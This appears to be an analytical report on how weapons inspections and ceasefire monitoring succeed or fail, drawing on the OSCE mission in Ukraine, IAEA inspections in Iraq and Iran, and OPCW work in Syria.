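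Losses and long contract negotiations grounded the long-range drones for more than 18 months, until March 2018. In August and October that year, they filmed vehicles, including a truck carrying an armoured personnel carrier, crossing between Ukraine and Russia on a dirt road with no border post, and the mission published the footage. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020), in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*, report that from July to September 2019 long-range drones found 44% of the weapons that violated the withdrawal lines, while patrols found 34%. Four-fifths of these weapons were in areas outside government control, where 92% of the restrictions occurred. Drones had partly restored the mission's ability to detect violations there.

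Forces on the ground could not reach the satellites, but satellite pictures often arrived too late to help plan patrols. Acoustic sensors, which locate gunfire by its sound, had no clear success. Each new device also gave staff more data to sort and check, on top of up to 60 patrol reports a day.

Researchers planning for a new ceasefire in Ukraine are looking for equipment that is harder to obstruct. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp 2026) considers which technologies could help, and *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Egeland and Dando 2025) argues for geophysical sensors, which can detect explosions from far away. These could fill gaps in detection, but they would not solve the problem exposed by the 2018 footage. Monitors filmed vehicles crossing the border illegally, and there was no agreed procedure for what should happen next.

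### More monitors

As the ceasefire kept failing, the OSCE's members enlarged the mission. They raised the target from the original 100 monitors to 500, and in March 2015 they authorised up to 1,000. The actual number settled between 700 and 800. The mission eventually cost more than €100 million a year, when the OSCE's budget for everything else was about €138 million.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz call the expansion an "overcompensation" that made governments feel they were acting. Under the deterrence condition, extra patrols could add little while the chance of a response stayed close to zero. The growth in numbers is documented, but this explanation for it rests on a few interviews with people who already knew how the mission had turned out. GPPi wrote the paper to advise European governments on a future ceasefire, so it had reason to focus on mistakes they might repeat. The Minsk agreements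 had also given the mission far more to do, which could explain much of the expansion more simply.

The additional staff did some good. Ertuğrul Apakan, the first chief monitor, believed that keeping monitors at bases near the front reduced shelling around some towns. But the organisation struggled to absorb them. It spent only 60% of its planned budget in 2016, and at one point more than eight levels of management separated a monitor from headquarters in Vienna. *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions* (Wittkowsky, 2022), which draws on the experience of German staff, describes slow recruitment, weak management and poorly maintained vehicles.

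The monitors were also unarmed civilians, and governments that called for bolder patrols were often reluctant to risk their own nationals. In April 2017 an explosion, probably from an anti-tank mine, killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic on patrol with the mission. The mission then restricted its patrols near the line to paved roads. Some governments barred their seconded monitors from dangerous areas, and a few monitors had to turn back mid-patrol. The mission had grown much larger than its founders planned, but there were more places its staff could not visit.

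### Whether to name the violator

The mission reported violations without saying who had committed them. Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, counts this among the mission's main weaknesses. He accepts that naming the side responsible would probably have made the monitors' work harder, but thinks it might have shown both sides that violations had consequences. Friedrich and Mackiewicz agree, and add that with no sanctions available, attribution could have forced some accountability on Russia.

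Others think a monitoring mission should not try to assign blame. Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham (2021), in *Ceasefire monitoring*, argue that monitoring is better suited to building confidence and keeping communication open than to policing violations. A mission that accuses one side may lose that side's cooperation, and it is often hard to be sure who fired, let alone who fired first. The OSCE recommends that similar missions, too, report facts "without attributing blame". Hug said while in office that it was not the mission's job to decide who was guilty.

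Giardullo and colleagues write that the mandate barred attribution even when monitors knew who was responsible, but the passage they cite only tells the mission to "establish and report facts", which would include who fired a gun. The political constraints were probably stronger than the legal one. The country chairing the OSCE cleared every report before publication, and Russia could block the mission's extension each year. Russia also seconded 41 of the 766 monitors in late 2019, and critics suspected some of the 41 of spying. Umland thinks the threat of a Russian veto constantly influenced the OSCE's conduct, and he urges the organization to reduce "political censorship and self-censorship" in the reports, a problem that other missions share.

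Readers could often work out from the reports which side was responsible. Monitors examined craters to find the direction of fire, and when they named the village where they had seen a banned weapon, anyone with a map could tell which side it belonged to. Formal attribution would therefore have added less information than the debate suggests, but it could have given governments an official finding that was harder to ignore.

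Naming the violator in Ukraine might not have led to action, since naming Israel as the violator on the Golan brought none from the Security Council. A finding that shells had come from Donetsk also would not have disproved Moscow's claim that local rebels were fighting on their own. Evidence of Russian troops and weapons crossing the border would have done more to undermine that claim, but the mission could seldom get close enough to collect it.

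But confidence-building depends on both sides wanting to reassure each other, and Russia's departure from the joint centre suggests that it did not. The mission never tried naming violators systematically, so its records cannot settle the dispute. They do show what the mission would have lost if it had named them and the Russian-backed forces had responded by expelling it.

### Local truces and repairs

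Much of the mission's practical value came from short, local ceasefires. When shelling damaged a water pipe or power line near the front, monitors negotiated a "window of silence" with both sides and watched over the repair crews. According to the OSCE, between 2017 and 2019 they helped arrange and monitor 2,743 of these pauses and sent 6,700 patrols to support 278 repair projects. Hundreds of thousands of people on both sides of the line depended on this work for water, gas and electricity. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) notes that these truces were not part of the original mandate and recommends that future missions plan for them.

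The bridge at Stanytsia Luhanska shows how useful the monitors could be and how much they depended on politics. It was the only crossing point in the Luhansk region, and after it was destroyed in 2015, thousands of people a day had to climb over wooden ramps. Monitors watched the area for years, but the two sides did not pull back until Zelenskyy's initiative led them to do so in 2019. The monitors patrolled the area several times a day during the withdrawal, and the bridge reopened that November.

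The mission's defenders also value its reports, which it published almost every day, a new practice for the OSCE. It was also one of the few outside organisations in contact with civilians in areas outside government control. Wittkowsky criticises its management at length but concludes that it fulfilled the main parts of its mandate. This judgement is fair for the work monitors could do themselves, because the mandate never required them to stop the war.

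The larger claim, that the monitors' presence prevented worse violence, is much harder to test because there was no comparable front line without monitors. SCEEUS considers it most probable. The OSCE's history calls it "indisputable" that the monitors helped to keep violence in check, but this can be disputed, and the OSCE had an interest in the claim. Its admission that violations had few consequences is more convincing because it was embarrassing. The truces are better evidence still, because each repair required both sides to hold their fire at a known time and place. Judged by the truces, the mission was far from inert as a local mediator, even though its reports on heavy weapons and the border changed very little.

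In 2021 Umland compared the mission to a thermometer, and expected that expelling it or restricting it further would be an early warning of violence. In April that year the OSCE's secretary general complained of heavy interference with the mission's equipment at a time of rising tension. But obstruction had been routine since 2015, so it was difficult to recognise as a warning.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and the OSCE evacuated its international staff. On 31 March Russia refused to extend the mandate, and the mission began to close. Shelling killed one of its Ukrainian employees in Kharkiv. In Donetsk and Luhansk, Russian-backed authorities detained several others. Moscow accused them of passing information to the Ukrainian army, and some were still in custody more than 500 days later.

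## Before-and-after comparisons: nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Iran

Nuclear inspectors have worked under several different sets of rules in both Iraq and Iran, and what they found under each set is some of the best evidence on how much access matters. No similar comparison is possible for the OSCE's monitors in Ukraine, because they never had good access to the places that mattered most.

### Comparing a country with itself

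Comparisons between countries tend to confuse the effect of access with the effect of a government's willingness to disarm. South Africa is a standard example of successful nuclear inspection. Its government had secretly dismantled seven nuclear explosive devices by 1991, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023). In 1993 it declared the programme and invited the IAEA to every site involved. Iraq spent the same years hiding equipment and documents from inspectors. South Africa opened its sites to prove it had already disarmed, but someone comparing only these two countries might conclude that broad access leads to disarmament.

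Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq from 1979 to 2003, with much the same ambitions and many of the same engineers. If inspectors there suddenly found far more after their rules changed, the new rules are a plausible cause. But governments usually rewrite access rules after a war or a scandal, when they are also imposing sanctions or threatening force.

Judging a period without inspectors also requires evidence from someone else. For Iraq, this came from the Iraq Survey Group, a team of weapons experts that the invading governments set up in 2003. It had unlimited access in occupied Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Its final report of September 2004 undercut Washington's main reason for the war, so loyalty to its sponsors is unlikely to explain its conclusions. Charles Duelfer, who led the group by then, told the US Senate that he could not rule out leftover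 stocks but judged that none existed, RFE/RL reported.

### Iraq under four sets of rules

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities twice a year. These were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. They took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). A former safeguards official recalls in a video series by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that the visits came each April and November, so even the inspected buildings were free for other work in between.

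Iraq used the rest of Tuwaitha, and several factories elsewhere, for a secret programme that ran from mining uranium to designing a bomb. After the Gulf War, the IAEA team leader Dimitri Perricos said his inspectors had found "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha" where their colleagues had never been. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as saying that Iraq had done most of its clandestine development there. The earlier inspectors had checked what the rules required. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the press had speculated about secret work for years, but national governments held what little extra information existed.

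In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA was put in charge of nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 km. Their inspectors could go anywhere and destroy what they found. Iraq at first declared mainly its known civilian facilities and omitted the factories it had built for the weapons programme. Using information from other governments, inspectors exposed the programme within months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq insisted that its Al Atheer site only made materials, then admitted on 21 October 1991 that the site also served the weapons work.

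Iraq's own account, *Iraq Implements Its Previous Nuclear Programme*, lists 560 IAEA site inspections by December 1998, an average of about 74 a year. SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group* reproduces the group's later finding that Saddam first tried to conceal the entire nuclear programme, but that aggressive inspections "forced Saddam to admit the existence of the program" and give up parts of it.

Other things had changed as well. Iraq had just lost a war, bombing had damaged some of the sites, and sanctions blocked most of its trade. Inspectors also missed important parts of the weapons programmes, despite more than four years of nearly unlimited legal access. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the programmes, fled to Jordan. Partly because it feared what he might reveal, Iraq then released much material about its centrifuges, the machines that enrich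 uranium, and about the bomb's explosive package. It also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into weapons. It had admitted making the agents only the month before, in response to UNSCOM's questions about imported supplies.

The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. The Iraqi government refused to let them back, partly because of UNSCOM's links with Western intelligence services. For the next four years, the IAEA could make only an annual check of the uranium it had left under seal, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which waited almost three years to enter Iraq.

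Iraq did not become much more dangerous during the four years without inspectors, but other governments knew much less about its weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's weapons capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam largely did not rebuild it while the inspectors were away. Its evidence suggested that he wanted to rebuild only after sanctions ended, so sanctions may have done much to restrain him in these years. But other governments could not see that he was holding back. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was restarting its nuclear programme.

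Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new resolution, while American troops gathered in the Gulf. Iraq now opened sites promptly, including Saddam's palaces. UNMOVIC found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of many of them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Survey Group subsequently reached the same conclusion as ElBaradei's inspectors.

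The strongest evidence from Iraq comes from comparing inspections before and after the Gulf War. The secret programme existed in both periods, but inspectors uncovered it only after they could go beyond the declared buildings. The evidence that access changed Iraq's behaviour is weaker, because sanctions and the threat of force changed too. In 2003 the inspectors' findings were correct but did not prevent the invasion. UNMOVIC lasted until June 2007, more than four years after its last inspection in Iraq, because the Security Council was slow to close it.

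### The Additional Protocol

The failure at Tuwaitha changed what governments expected of safeguards. In another of PNNL's recordings, a participant in the reform explains that no proposal made sense unless it gave a high level of assurance that there was no undeclared activity. In 1993 the IAEA began "93+2", a programme planned to last two years. The first part used the agency's existing powers more fully, and the second, which required new legal authority, became the Additional Protocol.

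Drafting the protocol took more than two years. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) devotes a whole volume to the groundwork between 1991 and 1996. The IAEA's board approved the text in May 1997, and each state decides whether to accept it.

A state with only the older agreement mainly declares its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Under the protocol, it also declares its uranium mines, its enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, its factories for centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors check these declarations against each other, trade records and satellite images. If something does not fit, they can request "complementary access" under the protocol.

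Inspectors may also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) in a particle can show that somebody has enriched uranium, sometimes years after the equipment has gone. Removing every particle from a building is much harder than removing the equipment, which a government can do overnight.

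These rights would have applied directly to Tuwaitha. Iraq would have had to describe the other three-quarters of the site, and inspectors could have entered any building there at short notice. Al Atheer would have been harder to inspect because it was not part of a declared nuclear site. Inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about it, and Iraq could have disputed the request or offered access to somewhere nearby. The protocol does not give the IAEA the right UNSCOM had to roam a country.

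Iran shows how this works with a reluctant state. In 2020 it kept inspectors away from two suspected sites, Marivan and Varamin, for months, then agreed on 26 August to admit them. They promptly visited one site and took samples, and a visit to the other was planned for September, according to the Crisis Group, which studies conflicts. Samples from both sites contained uranium particles. In 2023 the IAEA said it had no more questions about the particles from Marivan, but Iran never explained those from Varamin to the agency's satisfaction. In June 2025, almost five years after inspectors visited Varamin, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because of that site.

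### Iran from the 2015 deal to the bombing

Iran's case is harder to interpret because nobody has searched the country afterwards as the Survey Group searched Iraq, but it offers more changes in access to compare. The dates for the Additional Protocol below come from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and the agency's later reports.

| Period | What inspectors could see | What Iran did | What else changed |
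|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared sites, plus Additional Protocol access | Suspended enrichment for much of the period | Talks with European governments |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Declared sites | Expanded enrichment, up to 20% | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| January 2016 to May 2019 | Declared sites, Additional Protocol access, centrifuge workshops | Kept within the main nuclear limits | Sanctions relief, then US withdrawal in May 2018 |
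| May 2019 to February 2021 | No formal change | Broke the limits in stages | Renewed US sanctions |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Mainly declared nuclear sites | Enriched uranium up to 60% | Failed talks on restoring the deal |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Only sites that bombing had spared | Unknown at the bombed sites | Israeli and American strikes |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Only the Bushehr power plant | Unknown elsewhere | War |

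Under the 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg in return for sanctions relief. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. Cameras and electronic seals covered the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges, so inspectors could track each one from the factory.

The deal also set deadlines for disputes over access, which the Additional Protocol does not do. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up small experiments. Defenders replied that uranium particles would remain and that earlier disputes had dragged on for years. The commission needed five votes to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany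 and the European Union could outvote Russia, China and Iran. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the other Western participants had only four votes.

For a year Iran largely kept to the limits anyway. Then it began breaking them in announced steps, while inspectors kept the access they had under the deal. In October 2019 the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) still described Iran as giving the IAEA additional information. Inspectors could still see what Iran was doing when it started to violate the deal, but the benefit Iran received for complying had changed, and good monitoring could not replace that benefit.

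On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops and to early information about planned facilities, but they could still visit declared enrichment plants, where they watched Iran become the only country without nuclear weapons to produce uranium enriched to 60%. That is a short technical step from the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of it. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

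On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, citing its failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

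### Inspections after the strikes

Iran closed some sites to inspectors but not others. In September 2025 its foreign minister and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country. Yet by 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this pattern when an inspected state starts to fear an attack.

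The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped. Inspectors went back to Bushehr in June and September. The plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, which makes it one of the least worrying sites in the country. On 22 June the US vice president, JD Vance, announced that inspectors would return to Iran, calling it "a major milestone". Tehran responded the next day that it had no plans to let them see the bombed facilities (Naharnet, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*, 2026).

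In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with the 2006 referral, after which the council ordered Iran to cooperate and then imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China dispute the referral's legal basis and can veto any new measure. The council met in October, but the new referral appeared largely symbolic, according to an AFP story in Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

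The bombed sites were still closed at the end of November. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA must condemn the strikes before it could ask to inspect the sites (Benari, 2026, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*).

### Stonewalling or self-protection

Western governments argue that Iran is evading a legal duty. France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the IAEA's board in September that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In their joint statement, which the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accept that safety concerns affected inspections but cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now prevents them. In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling".

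Iran's foreign ministry replies that the alleged non-compliance results from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian officials also point to continuing threats from President Trump and to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The most concrete reason comes from a statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It says that inspection results would reach the United States as a member of the IAEA's board, and that Iran has no "solid guarantee" that Washington would not use them to choose targets.

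This fear is reasonable, because an inspector needs to know where the enriched uranium is and whether the tunnels are open, and so does anyone planning to bomb it. The second round of attacks came two days after Iran and the United States held talks in Geneva with Grossi present. Legal duties do not remove this danger, and the Western statements hardly address it.

But fear of new strikes does not explain the whole record. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for more than four years before the 2025 bombing, and had long given inadequate answers about the undeclared sites. Saboteurs had attacked its facilities in those years, and Iran suspected that IAEA cameras had helped them. This may explain some of the refusals, but not the inadequate answers. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, and Iran did not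 accept. By November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's conditions have also changed. PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that in August Eslami made a practical request for an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime. A condemnation from the IAEA would not protect Iran's tunnels, though Iran might take it as evidence of impartiality. Grossi had already told the board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he recalled IAEA resolutions stating that such attacks violate international law.

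Iran could be refusing inspections to protect the uranium from bombs, to hide it from inspectors, or to gain leverage in negotiations by keeping it unaccounted for. The refusals look much the same in each case. In September, Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that bargaining is at least part of the explanation. One way to find out would be to offer inspections with credible protection from attack and see whether Iran accepted, but nobody has made that offer.

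### The worth of a right that nobody can use

The IAEA's formal authority in Iran grew after the bombing. On 28 September 2025, six older Security Council resolutions came back into force because Iran and the Western powers had failed to restore the 2015 deal. They require Iran to stop enriching uranium and to give the IAEA whatever access it requests to verify this. They also call on Iran, but do not require it, to follow and ratify the Additional Protocol. Iran rejects the resolutions as void. Five months after they came back into force, inspectors had less access than at any time in the previous two decades.

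A right in this condition is still useful because it makes a refusal a violation, which the board can record and refer to the council. Without it, Western governments would be asking Iran for a favour. Iran continues to say that it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, so the agreement also provides terms for a return. However, these benefits are for diplomats, and they depend on somebody responding. Enforcing one right can also lead a government to withdraw another. The council did respond in 2006, but Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month as the referral and kept inspectors on the narrower rules for almost ten years.

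Inspectors had stronger access rights in Iraq than in any of the other cases. Iraq had lost a war and accepted Resolution 687 as a condition of the ceasefire, but it still obstructed inspectors and eventually shut them out. It readmitted them when an invasion was near. A threat of force may therefore produce access when the inspected government believes that admitting inspectors will prevent an attack. Iran, by contrast, already had inspectors in the country when the bombing began in 2025.

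Spending on monitoring can also continue after inspectors lose access. In August 2025 the IAEA put the cost of monitoring Iran under the Additional Protocol and the 2015 deal at €10.4 million a year, including €4.6 million in voluntary contributions. Governments had pledged enough to fund the deal-related work until January 2026 (IAEA, 2025), although Iran had ended both arrangements more than four years earlier. Keeping staff ready for a new agreement is sensible, and €10.4 million is not much for that purpose, but the budget figures did not show that inspectors had lost this access.

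### What a gap in the record costs

The IAEA calls an unbroken record of nuclear material and equipment "continuity of knowledge." If the seal on a container is intact and the camera footage has no gaps, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. After a long enough break in the record, they have to start over with a physical count, without being certain what should be there.

The IAEA aims to be able to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. By the end of November 2026, it had not verified Iran's stock for more than 17 months. Satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspections. In February they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

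A late count may not settle the matter. The IAEA treats about 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of that isotope, more than ten times that amount. If Iran one day showed inspectors 400 kg and attributed the missing 41 kg to the bombing, about 25 kg of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for. Debris and samples might support Iran's explanation, but uncertainty about less than a tenth of the original stock is enough to conceal material for one weapon.

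Centrifuges are a worse problem, because inspectors have not seen the workshops since February 2021 and have no recent total to compare with a new count. If they found 2,000 machines in a warehouse, they would not know whether Iran had made 2,000 or 3,000. They would have to reconstruct production from purchase records, interviews and leftover parts. Such a reconstruction is possible when the government wants it to succeed, as in South Africa.

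Gaps in verification can also hurt a government that is telling the truth. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons without inspectors present. Twelve years later it could not prove they were gone, and the United States took the gaps in its accounts as evidence that it was hiding them. If bombs buried or scattered some of Iran's uranium, Iran may have the same difficulty accounting for it, and every month without a count makes its eventual explanation harder to check.

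The gap in inspectors' knowledge makes a new agreement harder to reach in a way that the bombing alone would not. Other governments need more intrusive inspections than before to regain the confidence they had in June 2025, but Iran can safely accept less inspection than before because it now fears that inspectors' findings will guide the next attack.

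## Records of use: which inspection powers are exercised

In Iran, inspectors hold rights that the government will not let them use. Other treaties contain powers that nobody has invoked, even though nobody has blocked them. It therefore helps to count how often each power has been used and to ask who had to act first.

| Power | Who must act first | Record of use |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspection of chemical plants | OPCW staff, following a yearly plan | 200 in 2025 |
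| OPCW challenge inspection | A government that suspects another | None since the treaty took effect in 1997 |
| OPCW attribution of attacks in Syria | OPCW staff, under a decision of 2018 | Five reports on seven incidents |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA's director general | Two attempts, one of them refused |
| Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty | Either party, by schedule or quota | 851 in 13 years |
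| New START inspections | Either party, within a yearly quota | 294 by early 2019, none since March 2020 |

### Routine work at chemical plants

Governments have declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons to the OPCW, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. OPCW inspectors checked the destruction of these stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Some older weapons remain in China, where Japan left large numbers of chemical munitions during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

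That figure comes from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), which also gives the latest totals for industry. In 2025 the OPCW carried out all 200 planned inspections of chemical plants, in 39 countries. Eleven were at sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, those with few uses other than weapons. Another 130 were at plants that make none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists but could be adapted to do so. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

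The OPCW completed its 1,000th inspection of any kind in July 2001, and by June 2014 it had carried out more than 5,500, according to the American Chemical Society. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW reached 3,000 inspections at industrial sites in August 2015.

By 2014, inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. At 200 visits a year, an average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, although the riskiest sites get more frequent visits. Routine inspectors also go only to sites that a government has declared, so a state can avoid routine inspection of a secret weapons plant by not declaring it.

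### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes challenge inspections to deal with secret plants. A government can request one anywhere in another member state, and Article IX obliges the accused state to let inspectors into the site unless the Executive Council stops the inspection. That state may protect secrets unrelated to the accusation, for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors pick only some of the rooms. Under the treaty's verification annex, it has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to open the area. Meanwhile, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site.

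No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though there have been occasions for one. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask the OPCW to inspect.

Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. An accuser has to give evidence, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accusation also damages relations with the accused state, which can retaliate by requesting an inspection of a military laboratory or a chemical company in the accuser's country.

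The accuser also runs the risk that inspectors will find nothing, even if its accusation is correct. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site holds banned weapons. If the weapons are there, inspectors have a 50% chance of finding them, because the owner has had several days to move them. The overall chance that inspectors find nothing is then 65%. The accused state could present that result as proof of innocence, and the Executive Council could ask whether the accuser had abused its rights.

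Accusers also have easier options than demanding an inspection of the accused state. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that their own investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died of poisoning with the toxin epibatidine. They had samples from his remains, so they could publish a conclusion without sending anyone to Russia. A government that believes it is the victim can invite inspectors onto its own territory. The OPCW has made three such visits to Ukraine, and samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare.

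*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an article by a legal scholar, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later. An inspection would have been easier to defend in law, and the article questions whether one of the targets was well chosen. But the allies wanted to punish the attack as well as learn about it, and an inspection would have given Syria time to clear the buildings.

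The right to request a challenge inspection can deter violations even if no one uses it, as its defenders point out. A government planning a secret plant has to allow for the possibility of a visit, and we cannot observe the plants that were never built for this reason. But this deterrence depends on the chance that some government will request an inspection, and that chance looks smaller each time governments leave a suspicion untested. The right did not deter Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, declared weapons at 26 locations, and may have left out more than 100 others. For 11 years no government requested a challenge inspection at any of these sites, although many said publicly that Syria's declaration was false.

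### A team that names attackers

At first, the OPCW's investigators in Syria could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW named culprits from 2016 until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's conference of member states, where a two-thirds majority is enough and no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

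The resulting Investigation and Identification Team has published five reports on seven incidents, attributing six incidents to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State group. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe, is weaker than a criminal court would require. In the fifth report, from January 2026, the team concluded that a government helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder onto a system of caves in an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The investigation took 21 months and ended more than nine years after the attack.

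In response to the first report, issued in 2020, the Executive Council told Syria to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved in the attacks. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Syria could no longer vote or hold any office in the organisation. No member had received such a penalty before, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

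It was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Russia and Iran voted against it and kept supporting the Syrian government, and losing a vote in The Hague did President Bashar al-Assad little harm. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* quotes Syria's new envoy as saying that Assad's forces used chemical weapons for 12 years, most recently on 5 December 2024, three days before he fell. The envoy represents the people who overthrew Assad, and the OPCW's team has not attributed that attack to anyone. The latest attack the team has blamed on the government took place in Douma, two months before the vote that created the team. Fear of being named may have discouraged later attacks on that scale, but by then Assad was also winning the war and needed them less.

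The team's powers cover only Syria. The 2018 decision mentions the value of identifying attackers everywhere, but the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, reads this as a principle that gives his staff no new task. Member states would have to make a new decision to cover Ukraine or any other country. Arias was blunter about the reported chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, telling the council in March 2026 that his staff has "no authority to act on its own initiative" there.

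### Syria after Assad

When Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's government changed but the treaty and the OPCW's inspectors stayed the same. Syria therefore offers a test of how a change of government affects inspections, which Iraq and Iran could not provide because their access rules changed under the same government.

In its *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), the OPCW complained of 11 years of obstruction under Assad. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reported that Arias, the Director-General, went to Damascus in February 2025 with a nine-point plan for the interim president. Over the following year his inspectors visited 20 suspected locations, interviewed people who had worked on the weapons programme and collected about 6,000 documents. Syrian officials then handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 further pages. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that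 dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found at the newly opened sites.

The inspectors gained all this without any new right of access, which strongly supports the political explanation of inertness. But the work was still difficult, even with a willing government. In August 2025 experts from Assad's programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place, but the area was unsafe and the team could not visit until late January. When the team arrived, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. Syria promised to investigate. The OPCW could not tell whether the cylinders had been removed through carelessness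 or to conceal them, and 19 of its 26 long-standing questions about Syria's declarations were still open in March.

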